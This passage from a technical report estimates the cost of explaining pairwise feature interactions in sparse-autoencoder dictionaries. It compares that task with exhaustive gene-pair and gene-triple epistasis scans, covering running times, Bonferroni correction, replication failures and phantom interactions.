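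This approach brings back the storage problem during training, because every pair needs its own switch. For 4.5 million features, 10^13 switches at 4 bytes each take up 40 terabytes, the memory of 500 H100s. Drori suggests training without switches at first, then using co-firing to choose about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature. The switches for these candidates would take up only 18 gigabytes, but training could never restore a connection left out of this selection.

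### The price of explanations

Researchers usually explain features by giving a language model examples of text that activate them and asking what the examples have in common. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the cost of one attempt at about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, or $0.003 with GPT-4o. Checking the explanation can cost much more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, $45 of it on scoring. That study used the open-source pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), which already includes scoring methods designed to be cheaper than earlier ones.

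An AI agent can also test its own explanation on new text and revise it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), this costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini and under $0.13 with frontier models. The table uses the same cost for explaining a pair as for explaining a feature. That figure may be too low, because a pair involves two features and the relation between them.

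| Method | Price each | 10^6 pairs | 10^9 pairs | 10^13 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0002 | $200 | $200,000 | $2 billion |
| One attempt, GPT-4o | $0.003 | $3,000 | $3 million | $30 billion |
| Agent, GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | $6,000 | $6 million | $60 billion |
| Explanation with scoring | $0.093 | $93,000 | $93 million | $930 billion |
| Agent, frontier model | up to $0.13 | $130,000 | $130 million | $1.3 trillion |

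Computing the 10^13 virtual weights takes under 3 minutes on an H100 and costs about 15 cents at an assumed $3 an hour. Explaining them all costs at least $2 billion, so the explanation budget may determine the cutoff. With $1 million, a researcher could explain 5 billion pairs at the lowest price, or about 1,100 for each of the 4.5 million features. With scoring, the same budget would cover 11 million pairs, or between two and three per feature. If the weights followed a normal distribution, the cutoff would be 3.3 standard deviations above the average for 5 billion pairs and 4.7 for 11 million. Under the same assumption, the WeightLens cutoff of three standard deviations would keep 13.5 billion pairs, which would cost $2.7 million to explain at the lowest price and $1.25 billion with scoring.

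Many explanations would also fail. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain when single weights matter. They removed a weight, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 candidate rules for recognizing such places. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only in those places recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

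On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed in the sparse model from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, as did 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori had trained on simple stories. In a dense version of Drori's model, 1.5% passed, and in Pythia-70m, 0.4% did. If each of the 100 candidates cost as much as the cheapest feature explanation, trying to explain one weight would cost 2 cents, and each success would cost about 13 cents in the first sparse model and $5 in Pythia-70m. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test connections between dictionary features, which might be easier to explain than a dense model's raw weights.

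## Exhaustive pair and triple scans in genetics

Nobody has reported scoring every pair in a dictionary of millions of features, but geneticists have run the same kind of scan on even more pairs. They look for epistasis, where gene variants affect a trait only in combination. For example, *GWAIS-Web* (Wienbrandt, Prieß and Ellinghaus, 2026) describes a variant of the gene ERAP1 that strongly affects the risk of psoriasis only in people who also carry a risk variant of HLA-C.

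Most of these variants are single positions in the DNA where people differ by one letter. A person has two copies of each position, so they can have zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter, and two variants have nine possible combinations. To score a pair, a program counts how many people with a disease and how many without it have each combination. It then tests whether these 18 counts differ from what the variants' separate effects predict. A triple needs 54 counts. Half a million variants, a common number for one study, form 1.25 × 10^11 pairs and 2 × 10^16 triples.

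### Measured running times

*BOOST* was an early program for scoring all pairs. It stores three strings of bits for each variant, one for each genotype, with one bit per person, according to *A survey about methods dedicated to epistasis detection*. Combining two strings with a logical AND and counting the ones gives one entry of the table. *Parallel Accelerated Vector Similarity Calculations for Genomics Applications* (2017) reports that a GPU version, GBOOST, made about 64 billion comparisons a second on a consumer graphics card from 2009, where one comparison means looking at one combination of variants in one person. At that rate, scoring all pairs of half a million variants in 5,000 people takes under three hours.

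A much larger scan ran on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Enabling Comparative Genomics at Exascale* (Joubert, 2019) reports that the program CoMet compared all pairs of 81 million vectors from a public human genome dataset, each with 600,000 entries. That is 3.3 × 10^15 pairs, seven times as many as in the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary. The job took 3.3 hours on 3,000 of Summit's nodes, which have six GPUs each. The reported speed implies about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, half as many as it took to train Gemma 2 2B.

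Scans of ordinary size no longer need a supercomputer. The web service of Wienbrandt and colleagues uses one GPU and two FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips. It scored all pairs of a million variants in 50,000 simulated people in just under four hours. On real data from a COVID-19 study, with 443,401 variants and 16,739 people, it took 33 minutes. The standard software, PLINK, took over 20 days on ordinary processors and gave nearly identical results.

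In *EPIClear*, Nobre, Graça and colleagues (2025) scanned all triples of 32,768 variants from a study of type 1 diabetes in 25 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU. They estimate that scanning all triples of the dataset's 500,568 variants would take about two months on the same GPU.

| Program | Hardware | Variants | Samples | Order | Time | Comparisons a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAIS-Web | 1 GPU, 2 FPGAs | 1 million | 50,000 | Pairs | 3.9 hours | 1.8 × 10^12 |
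| CoMet | 18,000 V100 GPUs | 81 million | 600,000 | Pairs | 3.3 hours | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| EPIClear | 1 A100 GPU | 32,768 | 5,004 | Triples | 25 minutes | 1.9 × 10^13 |

The last column is the number of combinations multiplied by the number of samples, divided by the running time. It is only a rough guide to relative speed, because the programs calculate different scores. Speed also depends on the number of samples. With 524,288 simulated samples, EPIClear made at least 3.5 × 10^14 comparisons a second on the same type of GPU.

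### How the programs save work

CoMet originally counted combinations with bit operations. Joubert describes a faster version that replaces each genetic entry with two small whole numbers and multiplies the resulting matrices in 16-bit precision. GPUs have special hardware for such products, and using it made the program four times faster. The low precision does not reduce accuracy, because the inputs are small whole numbers and the program adds up the counts in 32-bit precision.

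Newer GPUs can multiply matrices of single bits. Nobre and colleagues calculate that EPIClear processes 129 times as many triples per GPU as CoMet did on Summit. Hardware accounts for a factor of 40, since an A100's peak speed on single bits is 40 times that of Summit's GPUs on 16-bit numbers.

Most of the remaining improvement comes from skipping data. For each variant, EPIClear keeps only the people with a particular genotype and counts pairs of other variants among them. It counts 8 of the 27 genotype combinations this way and gets the rest by subtraction. If 100 people have certain genotypes at the first two variants, and 90 of them have zero or one copy of the third variant's rarer letter, the other 10 must have two.

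CoMet and EPIClear work through the combinations in blocks, as a tiled scan of virtual weights does. CoMet sends data to and from the GPUs while they compute, and it writes only significant scores to disk. In the large run it kept one result in 3 million, so reading, writing and other overhead took only 11% of the time. Storing a 2-byte score for every pair would have taken 6.6 petabytes.

GBOOST saves computation by scoring every pair with an approximate test, then running the exact test only on pairs that pass a cutoff. A search with sketched feature directions would do the same. According to *Discovering epistasis in large scale genetic association studies by exploiting graphics cards*, the approximation overestimates significance, so it seldom drops a pair that the exact test would keep.

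Once a program has the counts for a pair, running extra tests adds little time. A single scan of 100,000 variants took Wienbrandt and colleagues 289 seconds with all their pairwise tests and 286 seconds with only one. A scan of feature pairs could likewise calculate several scores for each block before overwriting it, which would reduce the need for repeat runs.

### Correcting for 10^13 tests

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, about 500 billion of 10^13 unrelated pairs would pass by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests:

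0.05 / 10^13 = 5 × 10^-15.

This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole scan to at most 5%. If errors are normally distributed, an estimate must then be 7.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 2. Achieving an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size takes about ten times as much data as it would for a single pair chosen in advance.

A 4.5-million-feature dictionary has 1.5 × 10^19 triples, 1.5 million times the number of pairs, which lowers the cutoff to about 3 × 10^-21, or 9.5 standard errors. Detecting an effect of the same size still takes only about 40% more data than for pairs. The greater difficulty is that any particular combination of three occurs in fewer people or tokens.

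Rare variants cause the same problem for pairs. Murk and DeWan (2016), in *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, left out every variant whose rarer letter made up less than 15% of copies, because they had little chance of detecting its interactions. The average feature in the Haiku dictionary is much rarer, active on 0.0008% of tokens.

### How often the interactions replicate

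Murk and DeWan tested the 45 billion pairs formed by the remaining 300,000 or so variants for each of ten diseases in a group of 45,171 people, some of whom they set aside to check the results. Only one pair, for a fungal skin infection, passed the corrected cutoff of 10^-12, and its effect was in the opposite direction in the people set aside. For seven of the diseases, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that changes the odds of disease by a factor of 1.5. Strong interactions between common variants are probably rare in these diseases, but the study could easily have missed weaker ones.

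In *Exhaustive search for epistatic effects on the human methylome*, Egli, Vukojevic and colleagues (2017) studied chemical marks at 395,431 sites on the DNA, a trait more directly under genetic control. For each site, they tested all pairs of 192,955 variants in 533 people, then checked the significant results in another 319.

| Stage | Results left |
|---|---|
| Tests in the first group | 7.36 × 10^15 |
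| Significant after correction | 8,608,567 |
| Significant in the second group | 4,816 |
| Passed further checks of significance and direction | 2,262 |
| Significant after accounting for individual effects | 239 |
| Variants not correlated with each other | 55 |

The second group was small, so some of the results that failed to replicate in it may have been real. The later losses are harder to dismiss, because about 90% of the replicated results disappeared when Egli and colleagues accounted for the effects of individual variants.

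Those losses occur because a third variant can make a pair appear to interact. Suppose variant C affects a site by itself, A and B have no effect, and people who have both A and B tend to have C. The combination of A and B then predicts the state of the site better than their separate effects do, so the pair passes a test for interaction. Egli and colleagues found one pair whose interaction had a p-value of 3.3 × 10^-18, below their corrected cutoff, but a third variant fully explained it. Such a result can replicate because the same variants are usually correlated in both groups.

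A well-known 2014 letter in *Nature* reported 501 pairs of variants that appeared to interact in their effects on gene expression, and its title described the interactions as replicated. Nearly all of its authors later agreed to retract it, after new work had left their interpretation "no longer fully valid", according to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021). *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* (Hemani, Powell and Wang, 2021) addressed false interactions between variants that are not inherited together. Excluding correlated pairs, the last step in the table, may therefore not remove every false interaction.

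### Testing fewer combinations

Some geneticists now avoid the full scan. *EpiSNPdb* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 types of cancer and first selected variants with at least weak evidence of an individual effect. This left an average of about 10,800 of 554,988 variants per cancer and reduced the number of pairs from 154 billion to about 59 million. Like a search for triples that starts from strong pairs, this selection can miss variants that have an effect only in combination.

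Egli and colleagues ran both a full scan and a smaller search that tested only nearby variants with individual effects. The smaller search needed 7.2 million interaction tests, about a billionth as many as the full scan. It found interactions at 281 sites, compared with 174 for the full scan, possibly because it had a less strict cutoff and included more variants near each site. But it missed 123 of the sites that the full scan found.

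Another option is to test whether a variant's effect depends on the rest of the genome as a whole, which takes one test per variant instead of one per pair. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* split a large British dataset in half and found three significant results in one half, all of which replicated in the other. All five results that could be checked in a large American dataset also replicated.

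Testing whether a variant's effect depends on a person's polygenic score, a weighted sum over many variants, doesn't identify which variants interact with it, but a researcher can look for them afterwards. *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank* found 144 cases in which a variant's effect depended on the score. The researchers then tested one of these variants for interaction with every other variant and found five peaks across the genome.

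### What applies to feature dictionaries

Virtual weights, like CoMet's scores, are inner products of pairs of vectors. The feature vectors are much shorter, with a few thousand entries instead of 600,000. Scoring every pair of features in the Haiku dictionary would take about 1/4,000 as many operations as CoMet's large run. Virtual weights come directly from the trained parameters, so they have no sampling error and need no correction for the number of tests. Unlike genotype counts, however, they have rounding error at low precision.

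Co-firing counts are even closer to the genetic case, because a feature that is either active or inactive takes one bit per token. But single-bit matrix products still process the inactive features. Even at an A100's peak single-bit speed, a dense count for the Haiku dictionary on a billion tokens would take 50,000 hours, while listing the active pairs would take 8 hours. EPIClear's method, which skips people without a given genotype, is more like listing. Applied to an average feature, it would skip nearly every token.

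False interactions can also appear between features. If two features tend to be active together when a third one is, a statistical analysis of recorded activations could attribute the third feature's effect to an interaction between the other two. Larger dictionaries may make this more common, because they split broad features into related ones. If the dictionary lacks the third feature, the researcher can't account for it. Ablation avoids the problem because the researcher changes the two features directly and leaves the third unchanged.

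Geneticists collect each person's data once and reuse it for every pair, but testing feature pairs causally by ablation requires a new run of the model for each pair and token. If an interaction's average effect is a tenth as large as its typical variation between tokens, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 7,500 tokens at a significance cutoff corrected for 10^13 pairs. Running that test on every pair in a 4.5-million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B would take about 13,000 times as much compute as training the model.

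Interpretability researchers can always run the model on more text, so they could use a loose cutoff at first and retest the survivors on new tokens. Geneticists would have to recruit another group of people to do the same. Interpretability researchers could also borrow the idea of testing one variant against all the others, by switching off one active feature at a time and checking whether its effect depends on which other features are active. With 235 active features per token, the runs for a billion tokens would take about 0.8% of the compute used to train the model on 10 trillion tokens, compared with 90% for testing every active pair.
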